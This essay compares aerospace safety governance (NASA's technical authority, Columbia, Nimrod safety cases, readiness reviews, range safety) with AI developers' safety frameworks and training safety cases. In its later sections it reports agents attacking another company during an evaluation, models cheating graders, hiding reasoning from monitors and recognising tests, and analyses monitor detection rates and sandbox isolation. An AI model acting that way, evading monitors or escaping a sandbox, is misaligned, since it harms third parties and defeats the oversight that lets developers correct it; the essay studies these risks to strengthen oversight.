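NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the arrangement as an implementation of R7.5-1. That seems fair for waivers, but the board had asked for a single authority funded directly by headquarters, and NASA delegates authority through the centre directors. Like Marshall's head of reliability before Challenger, a technical authority at a centre could answer to a director with a strong interest in a project, so it matters who controls that person's budget and career. NASA has kept the arrangement. Its Mission Support Council reviewed the structure in 2018 and ordered no change, according to a memo on the *Technical Authority BSA Implementation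 Plan* (2018).

### How a technical authority can lose its influence

NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to look for risks in the original 2005 design. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) built a computer model of the Shuttle programme with the new authority added. System dynamics simulates feedback over time. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, a balancing loop counteracts it, and delays between cause and effect can make the system unstable.

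In one reinforcing loop in the model, a successful launch raises managers' expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often. If the extra launches also succeed, expectations rise again. A long run without accidents also makes safety look like a solved problem, so the safety budget shrinks. Accidents may not follow for years, and managers take the delay as evidence that the cuts did no harm.

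The full model had nine linked parts:

- technical risk
- money for safety
- safety staff and their skills
- the ageing of the Shuttle
- the launch rate
- the effectiveness of safety work
- learning from incidents
- management's perception of success
- the technical authority itself

The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, varying the settings for the technical authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time, although complacency slowly weakened it. In the rest, its effectiveness rose briefly and then collapsed.

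The collapses happened when the authority had some combination of too few staff, too little money or support, and no power to affect operational decisions. The last of these conditions comes from the fuller account in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007). Once the authority started to lose credibility, its decline reinforced itself. Accidents then prompted NASA to spend more on safety, but by then people had stopped listening to the authority. Its staff were overwhelmed with problems and began to issue large numbers of waivers so that the Shuttle could keep flying.

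An overloaded authority can become less effective even if everyone in it is competent. At first its staff handle more incidents by investigating faster. Past a certain point they cut corners, their fixes become less effective, and more incidents come back to them. The researchers saw this as a reason to distribute technical decisions among more people. They also worried that the trusted agents, who supplied much of the information the warrant holders relied on, had no protection from project pressures.

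In the simulations, waivers were a poor early warning because they accumulated only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation rose at the same time as the risk, so it gave an earlier signal, but it can be misleadingly low if projects don't report their problems. The most promising sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees have a good sense of which jobs carry prestige. NASA could get some measure of this from turnover and job applications.

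These results are useful mainly as a list of things to watch. The 75% is a share of simulated cases around a starting point the researchers chose, not the probability that a real technical authority would succeed. The team based the model on the lead researcher's long association with NASA, conversations with current and former employees, accident reports and the plan for the authority. NASA's structure was also changing so quickly that, according to the 2007 report, the models needed updating. Still, Leveson and colleagues think the protections NASA added after the 1986 Challenger accident slowly degraded under the same pressures as before, which resembles the mechanism in the model.

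The team's wider hazard analysis found about 250 risks in the design, which fell into four groups: the authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect. Forbidding safe things and taking too long would also reduce its support within NASA. In later simulations of the programme to build the Shuttle's successors, Dulac and colleagues found that giving safety staff more power greatly improved safety and slightly increased the programme's cost and duration. Strictly enforcing the schedule changed the completion date by less than 2% but made the system much less safe.

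### Who can change the thresholds at an AI developer

The threshold at which certain safeguards become compulsory is the closest equivalent to a technical requirement in a frontier safety framework. The developer usually writes the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite it later. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. A company that can set, judge and change its own thresholds has the same combination of powers that the Columbia board wanted to take away from the Shuttle programme.

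Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company also replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

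The company gave several reasons, most of them about competitors. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company cited a lack of effective regulation.

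At NASA, falling behind would have been a schedule concern and therefore outside a technical authority's remit. This is less clear for AI. A delayed Shuttle did not cause anybody else to launch a more dangerous one, but a pause at one AI developer might give more influence to a reckless competitor. If so, competitors' behaviour is a legitimate part of the safety question. But a company can make this argument at any time, and its executives have a commercial reason to find it convincing, so it is more important that somebody without that interest judges whether it holds in a particular case.

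Anthropic could have kept its requirement and waived it for one model at a time. The requirement would then have applied to the next model by default, and a record would have shown who allowed each exception and why. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, which removed the standard outsiders could have used to measure an exception. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Others are less sure what it had promised. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the original approach had always allowed for "escape clauses" if other developers did not slow down.

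The new version does add something like a waiver process. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as covering both a model's overall risk and its *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to the risk from other developers' models. The reports also explain why the company decided to go ahead. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must both approve it. The people managing the release therefore can't decide on their own that the risk from competitors' models justifies going ahead. Whether this is a real check will depend on whether the trustees have their own analysts or see only what the company's staff prepare for them.

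Anthropic had revised the policy four more times in less than five months by the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign in a field that changes this fast, and Anthropic keeps a public changelog, but a developer could easily loosen a threshold just as a model is about to cross it. Developers could guard against this by applying any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. They could also copy Naval Reactors and record the reason for each threshold, so that anyone who wants to change it has to explain why that reason no longer applies.

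### A waiver register for an AI developer

A developer could keep all its exceptions in one register. The example below returns to the misuse classifier that falls just short of its target. The details are invented.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The requirement, the shortfall and the argument for going ahead | Classifier must stop 99% of test attacks but stops 98%; the missed attacks gave little useful help |
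| Owner | The person who has to fix the shortfall | Head of the classifier team |
| Condition | A limit that applies in the meantime | Access for vetted business customers only |
| Expiry date | The day the permission ends | 60 days after release, or at the next model version if that comes sooner |
| Approver | Someone who does not answer for the release date | The company's technical authority |
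| Renewals | How often the approver has extended it | None so far; a second renewal needs the board's consent |

The condition comes from SUBSAFE, which let submarines sail before recertification but kept them out of deep water. Such a limit gives the owner a reason to fix the problem, because the product team will want it lifted.

The expiry date stops old waivers from accumulating. If a developer grants four waivers a month and each ends after 60 days, about eight will be open at any time. Without expiry dates, 48 would be open after one year and 144 after three if nobody closed any. Access to the model should end automatically on the expiry date unless the approver has signed a renewal, because people soon start to ignore deadlines that have no consequences.

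Counting renewals addresses the pattern that preceded Challenger, when NASA waived one launch constraint six times in a row. With this register, the third waiver would have gone to the board. The approver should also have a fixed time to answer, perhaps a week, and enough staff to meet that deadline. Otherwise the product team will complain, with some justification, that the process is delaying the release, and will look for ways to avoid it.

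A register contains only the shortfalls that somebody has declared, and NASA's problem database had the same weakness with foam strikes. An AI developer's technical authority would therefore need access to the raw test results and the right to open an entry without waiting for the product team to request a waiver.

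## Hazard analysis and the written safety case

A waiver register is only useful for requirements that exist, and engineers write safety requirements for the hazards they have identified. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. Aerospace engineers look for hazards by working upward from the parts that might fail, or downward from the losses they want to prevent. In some industries, engineers must then write a *safety case*, an argument, based on evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

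### Working upward from the parts

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Engineers typically respond by adding a backup part, such as a second propellant valve on a spacecraft. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers use such analyses to make sure no single failure creates a hazard.

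Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) suits parts with well-known ways of failing, but it can miss dangers that arise between parts. An engineer studying the Shuttle's fuel tank might have recorded lost foam as damaged insulation, while another studying the wing might have found nothing wrong with it. The danger to Columbia was that foam from the tank could hit the wing, which neither engineer would have seen without considering both parts together.

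Boeing used to analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Shuttle programme no longer required this from 2001. Boeing then analysed only subsystems, and no office or person in the programme's management was responsible for combining the results. The board concluded that the critical items list process, which worked upward from components, could not replace a whole-vehicle analysis.

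NASA could not easily have filled the gap by checking the list for interactions, because its 5,396 entries made about 14.6 million possible pairs and far more combinations of three.

The 2001 decision probably did not cause the accident by itself. Managers had by then been accepting foam strikes for two decades, and NASA already had a hazard report about debris. The board found that many hazard reports relied on subjective wording such as "believed", so another report of the same quality might have changed little.

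### Working downward from the losses

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose team studied NASA's technical authority, developed *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when every part works. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A valve controller, a pilot and a programme manager all receive feedback and issue commands based on a model of the system's state, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

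An analyst using STPA takes four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what can give which commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask when each command would be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long.
4. Work out why a controller might do this, and write requirements that prevent it.

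In the Columbia case, the Mission Management Team would be a controller in the diagram. One unsafe action would be refusing to request images after a strike of unknown severity. The analyst would then ask why sensible managers might refuse, and could find out before the flight that engineers' e-mails had no reliable way to reach the managers.

STPA gives no probabilities, so a manager cannot use it to tell which of several hundred findings matters most. It also depends on an accurate diagram. If the official chart shows that the safety office can stop work, but the office never uses that power, an analyst who copies the chart will miss the hazard.

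### STPA for a test of an AI agent's cyber skills

Suppose a frontier AI developer wants to test how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks. It runs the model as an agent, which can take a series of actions with software tools, and gives it practice targets in a sandbox. The loss to prevent is harm by the agent to a third party, such as damage to another company's systems.

The hazard is that the agent can reach live systems while staff believe it cannot. If they knew about the connection, they could cancel the test or watch it more closely. An FMEA of the sandbox and its monitors might reveal no broken component, because each could work as designed while staff ran the test in an environment that nobody had isolated.

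In this invented example, the system includes the people who make the decisions: a test lead who starts and ends runs, an infrastructure team that prepares the environment, and an on-call officer who responds to alerts.

| Decision | How it becomes unsafe | Requirement | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the run | The test lead starts without confirming isolation | Someone outside the test team confirms isolation in writing before each run | Head of security |
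| Report a change | The infrastructure team changes the environment and does not tell the testers | Any change cancels the confirmation | Head of infrastructure |
| Pause the run | The on-call officer pauses too late | The run pauses automatically unless someone shows within a fixed time that the alert is false | Head of monitoring |
| End monitoring | Staff stop watching before all the agent's activity has ended | Monitoring continues until the on-call officer confirms that nothing is running | Head of monitoring |
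| Restart | A manager restarts before anyone knows the cause | Restarting needs a written finding from someone who does not answer for the schedule | Head of safety |

A competent test lead might start a run without confirmation for ordinary reasons. The last ten runs may have used the same environment without trouble, or a contractor may have built the environment and each side may assume the other checked it. Reminding the lead to be careful would not help much in either case. The requirement therefore assigns the check to someone else and prevents the run from starting until it is done.

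The on-call officer may order a stop too late because they are unsure the alert is real, and may also have to persuade a senior researcher to give up a day of expensive computing. If the default is to carry on, the person who sees danger has to prove it, as NASA required of the engineers who asked for images of Columbia.

OpenAI reversed this burden in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. Together, the two limits give an agent up to an hour to do harm. A developer should choose a shorter limit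 if its agents work too quickly for an hour to be safe.

The limit also affects staffing. If monitors raise 48 serious alerts a day and each takes half an hour to investigate, someone has to be investigating around the clock. With fewer staff, the developer will have to accept frequent pauses, and managers will be tempted to weaken the rule. The head of monitoring therefore needs a budget. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

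### What a safety case contains

Hazard analysis produces a list of dangers and requirements, and a safety case explains why the organisation thinks it has dealt with them well enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. By 2014, about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it.

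A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use, because a general claim such as "the robot is safe" is too vague to test. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the main danger may be to maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they go near it.

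The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers working on Columbia's foam strike left out this step. The title of one slide was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the Crater model tended to overestimate damage. Their evidence came from tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches, whereas they estimated the piece that hit Columbia at 1,920. Nothing on the slide explained why a model that was cautious about small pieces would also be cautious about one 640 times larger. (The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later put the ratio at 400.)

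An independent reviewer then looks for such gaps. The reviewer needs access to the original tests, because a summary may leave out the result that undermines the claim. Engineers also have to keep the case up to date. A new use, a design change or an unexpected failure can invalidate part of an argument that was sound when the reviewer approved it.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On September 2, 2006, the RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

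He found that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The danger had built up through design decisions over about 20 years. The original 1969 aircraft had a duct that carried hot air between the engines. A later version added a cooling system that kept part of the ductwork hot in flight, and a modification in the 1980s allowed the aircraft to refuel in the air. Together, these features created a fire risk that an analyst could miss by assessing each change separately.

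Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

But many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They set out to document its safety, and the work became a "tickbox" exercise. BAE handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the impression that it had finished. The project team did not read the reports carefully enough to notice, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading them properly.

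QinetiQ was formally independent as a separate company, but the adviser did too little analysis of its own to be able to disagree, much like the safety staff at the meetings about Columbia's wing. Hiring an outside reviewer therefore does not guarantee technical independence. A developer could check for it by asking how many claims the reviewer has rejected and which tests it has repeated.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to confirm safety. The Ministry of Defence did not adopt the idea, and a new name would probably have made little difference when reviewers did not read the document.

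### Why the RAF made named commanders responsible

Haddon-Cave also blamed the way the Ministry of Defence was organised. Budget cuts and repeated reorganisations had distracted the ministry from airworthiness, and responsibility was spread so widely that it was hard to tell who was accountable for a risk. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and fly military aircraft.

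Under the new authority's rules, named commanders became *duty holders*, who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. At the lowest of three levels, a delivery duty holder, often a station commander, manages the risk day to day. Any risk that officer cannot reduce enough goes up to an operating duty holder, and then to a senior duty holder, usually the head of the service. Duty holders can restrict or stop flying, and they cannot pass their accountability to a contractor that wrote the safety case.

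Each duty holder has to reduce risks until they are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which British engineers shorten to ALARP. This means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a safeguard costs $C$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$, the duty holder may decline it only when

$$C > k\,\Delta p\,L$$

where $k$ is greater than 1, to tilt the decision towards safety. For example, a safeguard might halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 billion, which is worth £500,000. With $k=3$, the duty holder would have to accept any price up to £1.5 million.

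A duty holder still wants the aircraft to fly, so this arrangement does not separate safety from operations as a technical authority does. Its advantage is that whoever accepts a risk knows they have done so. A station commander who cannot afford a repair can also refer the risk to a superior, who must then pay for the repair, restrict the flying or accept the risk in writing.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training continues

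AI researchers took up safety cases before developers had much experience writing them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Google DeepMind and Anthropic referred to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to cheat the grader, and an agent can cause harm during training, before the developer has decided whether to release it. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous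 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the management rules for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Someone other than the author writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond.
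- A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and internal oversight bodies can see the documents.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, staff have a plan for pausing every affected run.

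The dissent report is a good safeguard against the "safe anyway" assumption because it makes somebody responsible for arguing the opposite. Its value will depend on whether the dissenter can run tests and has a manager other than the training lead. The accountable leader resembles an RAF duty holder, but duty holders also answer to a regulator outside their chain of command, and OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent.

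In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He would also count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. He considers the list much better than current practice, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it is based on listed risks.

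OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. About two weeks later, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal left open who would enforce the thresholds.

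### Whether AI safety cases neglect established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but little of its method. Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, passing tests is not enough. The case also rests on the design decisions that made the system safe, and engineers maintain the case until the system goes out of service.

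They also found a published template with no argument linking the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The Columbia slide had the same gap. If a model fails 50 hacking tasks, someone still has to explain why those tasks represent what an attacker would try, and why the model would not do better with different tools or instructions.

The criticism of timing is fair for much of the work they survey, but less so for *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which included development as well as deployment. OpenAI's September proposal has the opposite gap, since it covers reinforcement learning but leaves out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The November reviews cover more stages, but the company would still need to connect them so that the argument for release includes any flaw that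 staff discover during training.

Frontier safety frameworks start from what a model can do, which makes older methods harder to apply. McDermid and colleagues point out that the ability to automate a cyberattack is not a hazard in the engineering sense, since the risk depends on who can use the model and what it can access. A developer could translate such a capability into hazards by working downward from a loss, as in the STPA example above.

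The ALARP rule is also hard to apply to extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. In the formula above, an infinite $L$ means that no safeguard is too expensive, so the developer could never justify going ahead. The York researchers suggest that the "grossly disproportionate" test eases this problem, but it can do so only if somebody puts a limit on $L$. A safety case for such a model would instead have to state a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. A company should not choose that number alone, because most of the people at risk would be outside the company.

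Other critics doubt whether the format helps at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a case for safety harms people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. The Nimrod safety case supports his worry. But test results also need interpretation, and a written argument at least gives critics specific steps to challenge.

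### Which claims a developer can support today

A developer can already produce good evidence for narrow claims about its own systems and staff, but claims about what a model will do in new situations are much harder to support.

| Claim | Evidence available now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The environment for this run is isolated | Configuration records, independent checks, attempts by the developer's strongest models to get out | A more capable model might succeed where earlier ones failed |
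| Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour | The share of planted examples that they catch | Unfamiliar behaviour, and models that do not reveal their reasoning |
| Staff can pause a run within the time limit | Unannounced drills and alert logs | Whether they would do so just before a major release |
| Training did not reward misbehaviour | Reviews of tasks and graders, tests during training | Flaws that reviewers missed in a very large set of tasks |
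| The model will not work against its developer | Behaviour in tests and internal use | Whether the model recognises tests, and how it will act with more access |

OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at the research stage. It depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and gives alignment a larger role as models get wider access. The safety case therefore has to rely more on evidence of alignment, the weakest evidence it has, as the model gains more opportunities to cause harm.

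Outside assessors have begun to test some of these claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is examining at OpenAI: whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The assessors' access is limited, though. One researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

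The claim about internal use shows how much the others matter. Suppose staff review $N$ sessions, find no attempts at subversion, and would have noticed a fraction $r$ of any that occurred. If sessions are independent, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

$$\frac{3}{rN}$$

With 100,000 sessions and a monitor that catches half the attempts, the limit is 6 in 100,000. A company that ran a million similar sessions a month could still have up to 60 attempts a month. The calculation also fails if $r$ is wrong, and planted examples give a poor estimate of $r$ for a model that hides its behaviour in ways the testers did not imagine.

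The claim about pausing is easier to check because it concerns people and procedures. A developer can raise a realistic, unannounced alert at three in the morning and time how long the run takes to stop. If the limit is 30 minutes and one drill in five takes longer, the safety case should report that failure rate and name the person who has to improve it.

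## Readiness reviews and the power to stop

A drill that shows a training run takes too long to stop is useful only if somebody can then refuse to start the run. Aerospace organisations make such decisions at a *readiness review*, a formal meeting where named people state whether a system may proceed. Some officials also have *stop authority*, the power to halt work without the consent of the manager responsible for the schedule. At NASA, a "no-go" at a review is often not final, but people say it as if it were, which makes it easy to confuse with stop authority.

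### How NASA decides that a crew may fly

NASA buys flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX and Boeing. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022), the company claims that its vehicle is ready, NASA staff check the claim, and a senior NASA official authorises the astronauts to fly. The manager of NASA's crew programme chairs the first flight readiness review. The head of the space operations directorate then chairs a second, at which each side gives a shorter version of its presentation. At the first review, the teams have to cover the following.

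| Team | What it presents |
|---|---|
| The company | Evidence that every system is ready for this mission, with the remaining risks and unfinished work |
| NASA's systems engineers | Changes to the certified design and to the hazard reports, and risks NASA has already accepted |
| NASA's spacecraft, rocket and operations offices | Problems on earlier flights, and significant departures from specification |
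| Technical authorities | Their own account of open work, anomalies and dissents |
| Flight operations | The mission plan and the crew's training |
| Space station programme | The results of its own readiness review |

An office that cannot endorse its part of the certificate files an exception. The exception describes the unmet condition, the risk to the flight and the expected completion date. Before launch, somebody must either finish the work or get the chair to accept the risk. Routine work that can only be done later, such as fuelling the rocket, does not need an exception.

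The chair ends the review by polling the board. The agency-level board has ten members, including the company's manager, the directors of three NASA centres, and NASA's chiefs of engineering, safety and health. Members are expected to comment on matters outside their own field. By contrast, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that people at the management meetings during Columbia's last flight felt pressure to keep quiet unless the discussion reached their field.

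The chair must consider the poll but does not have to follow it. The certificate offers somewhat more protection because every board member must sign it before it is complete. A NASA (2026) photograph from March 12 shows two senior officials after they signed the certificate for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon.

Anyone in the crew programme can file a *formal dissent*, which *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (Leitner, 2023) describes as a substantive disagreement important enough for higher management to review. The chair and someone from the dissenter's organisation jointly present the facts they agree on and their opposing recommendations. If the chair decides to go ahead, the dissent stays on record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. NASA also keeps the signed poll checklist and an audio recording. If this process had applied in 1986, Thiokol's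 objections to launching Challenger could have gone past Marshall to the programme manager, but only if someone had used it.

A review can delay a launch even without a formal dissent. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) recounts how an X-ray of the Shuttle Endeavour in December 2008 revealed a problem with a tapered plug that regulates flow in a valve. NASA held three readiness reviews before it launched the next Shuttle in March 2009.

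The rules become stricter in the last minutes. For missions under its launch services policy, NASA takes a final poll about five minutes before launch, and everyone polled must say "go". Nobody can waive a mandatory launch constraint once the final countdown has started. This makes sense because five minutes is too short to examine an argument for an exception.

### A launch that the safety chief opposed

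In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, declined to endorse the launch of the Shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam breaking off the ice-frost ramps on its fuel tank. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that NASA had classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", and that no Shuttle had flown with a system in that category before.

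"Probable" referred to 100 flights, but NASA planned only about 17 more. If it means a 50% chance of disaster over 100 flights, the chance over 17 is

$$1 - 0.5^{17/100} \approx 11\%$$

NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk. He argued that foam damage threatened the vehicle but not the crew, who could shelter in the space station until a rescue. His argument was weakened by the fact that a rescue Shuttle would have had the same ramps. He also wanted to finish the station before the Shuttle's retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese wrote on the certificate that they were no-go but did not object to the flight, and Discovery flew safely in July.

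This process was much better than the one before Challenger, because the person who decided had heard the objections and NASA made the review documents public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor voted no partly to make sure that Griffin made the decision. But any appeal would also have gone to Griffin. Dissenting votes can also become normal if launches regularly go ahead despite them. A NASA briefing carried by SpaceRef seems to describe the same outcome at a later review, where safety and engineering were again no-go but did not object.

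NASA's safety staff had a separate power to "suspend work", which NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007) mentions alongside dissent. This power could help them against a project manager, but it is less clear how a safety chief could use it against the administrator, who gives NASA's technical authorities their authority.

### Three keys to a launch

The 2002 task force that criticised NASA's safety arrangements also proposed that NASA, the contractor operating the Shuttle and an independent safety office each hold a "key" to the certification of flight readiness. The safety office could then stop any launch by withholding its key.

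The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that independent safety and verification were vital, but called the third key "not a perfect solution". It did not explain why in that passage, but its other proposals suggest two reasons. First, the board wanted an independent office that could also intervene after launch, when a launch key is no help. Second, it wanted its proposed technical authority to control requirements, waivers and the definition of an anomaly. An office that only holds a key gets involved after most of those decisions have been made, when a refusal is most expensive.

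Suppose each of three key holders misses a serious flaw half the time. If they judge independently, all three miss it 12.5% of the time, but if they all rely on the same misleading summary, the figure could be close to 50%. Extra keys also delay sound launches. If each holder wrongly refuses 5% of them, three holders together delay about 14%. The third key is therefore worth adding only if its holder can do separate analysis.

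### Independent verification of Air Force launches

The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, employed about 2,200 technical staff in 2003 and had its own laboratories. It worked on a launch from the design requirements to the review of the flight. Before launch, it sent the Air Force a letter stating that it had independently verified that the vehicle was ready. The Air Force was the customer and decided whether to launch, so the corporation's influence came more from its analysis than from a formal veto.

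The Columbia board credited this work with reducing engineering errors and put the probability of failure at 2.9% for the Air Force's expendable rockets, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. According to the board's endnote, the comparison comes from a September 2002 briefing by Joe Tomei at a forum hosted by the Aerospace Corporation itself. The corporation's interest in the result doesn't make the numbers wrong, but readers should know about it.

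The board did not say how many launches each group contained, which matters a great deal. One failure in 34 launches and six in 41 would produce the same percentages. If verification made no difference, the chance of the verified group having at most one of the seven failures would be

$$\frac{\binom{41}{7} + 34\binom{41}{6}}{\binom{75}{7}} \approx 9\%$$

If there had been three times as many launches with the same rates, chance would be a poor explanation. But the groups differed in more than verification. Commercial customers flew on some new rockets, including Boeing's Delta III, which failed on its first two launches in 1998 and 1999. The Air Force relied heavily on established designs and could spend more on checking valuable satellites. Even with verification, the Air Force lost three Titan IV missions between August 1998 and April 1999.

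A fairer comparison would match launches by rocket, age of the design and spending on quality control. Verification may have had a large benefit, but the 2.9% figure doesn't show how much of the difference it caused.

### Range safety officers

A *range safety officer* can stop a rocket after launch. At Cape Canaveral, this officer belongs to the US military and can command a rocket to destroy itself if it crosses limits set before the flight. The officer does not need the launch company's agreement, because the rocket could kill people under the flight path who had no part in the launch. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the officer destroyed its two boosters while they were still flying.

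Many rockets now carry a computer that tracks their position against preset limits and automatically ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. This means nobody has to make the decision under pressure, but somebody outside the company still needs to approve the limits and check that the system works. In SpaceX's first full Starship test in April 2023, for example, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after the system fired.

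An AI developer could build a cut-off that disconnects a training run from the network and suspends it when the run crosses a limit approved by an outside body. Stopping a run is much less destructive than blowing up a rocket, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from a recent one. The limits can therefore be stricter. Detecting when a run has crossed a limit is the harder problem, because a capable model, unlike a rocket, might hide what it is doing.

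### Starliner's return without its crew

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Helium leaked from the capsule's propulsion system, and five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters shut down as it approached the station. After weeks of testing, Boeing argued that the capsule could still bring the astronauts home safely.

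Under NASA's plan, Boeing chaired the flight's management team, but NASA kept the authority to accept any extra risk to the crew. The plan also required a separate review before the return. On August 24, 2024, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew because its engineers could not predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave. Unlike before the Challenger launch, the burden was on showing that the vehicle was safe. Starliner landed safely in September, but one safe landing is little evidence of whether the risk was acceptable.

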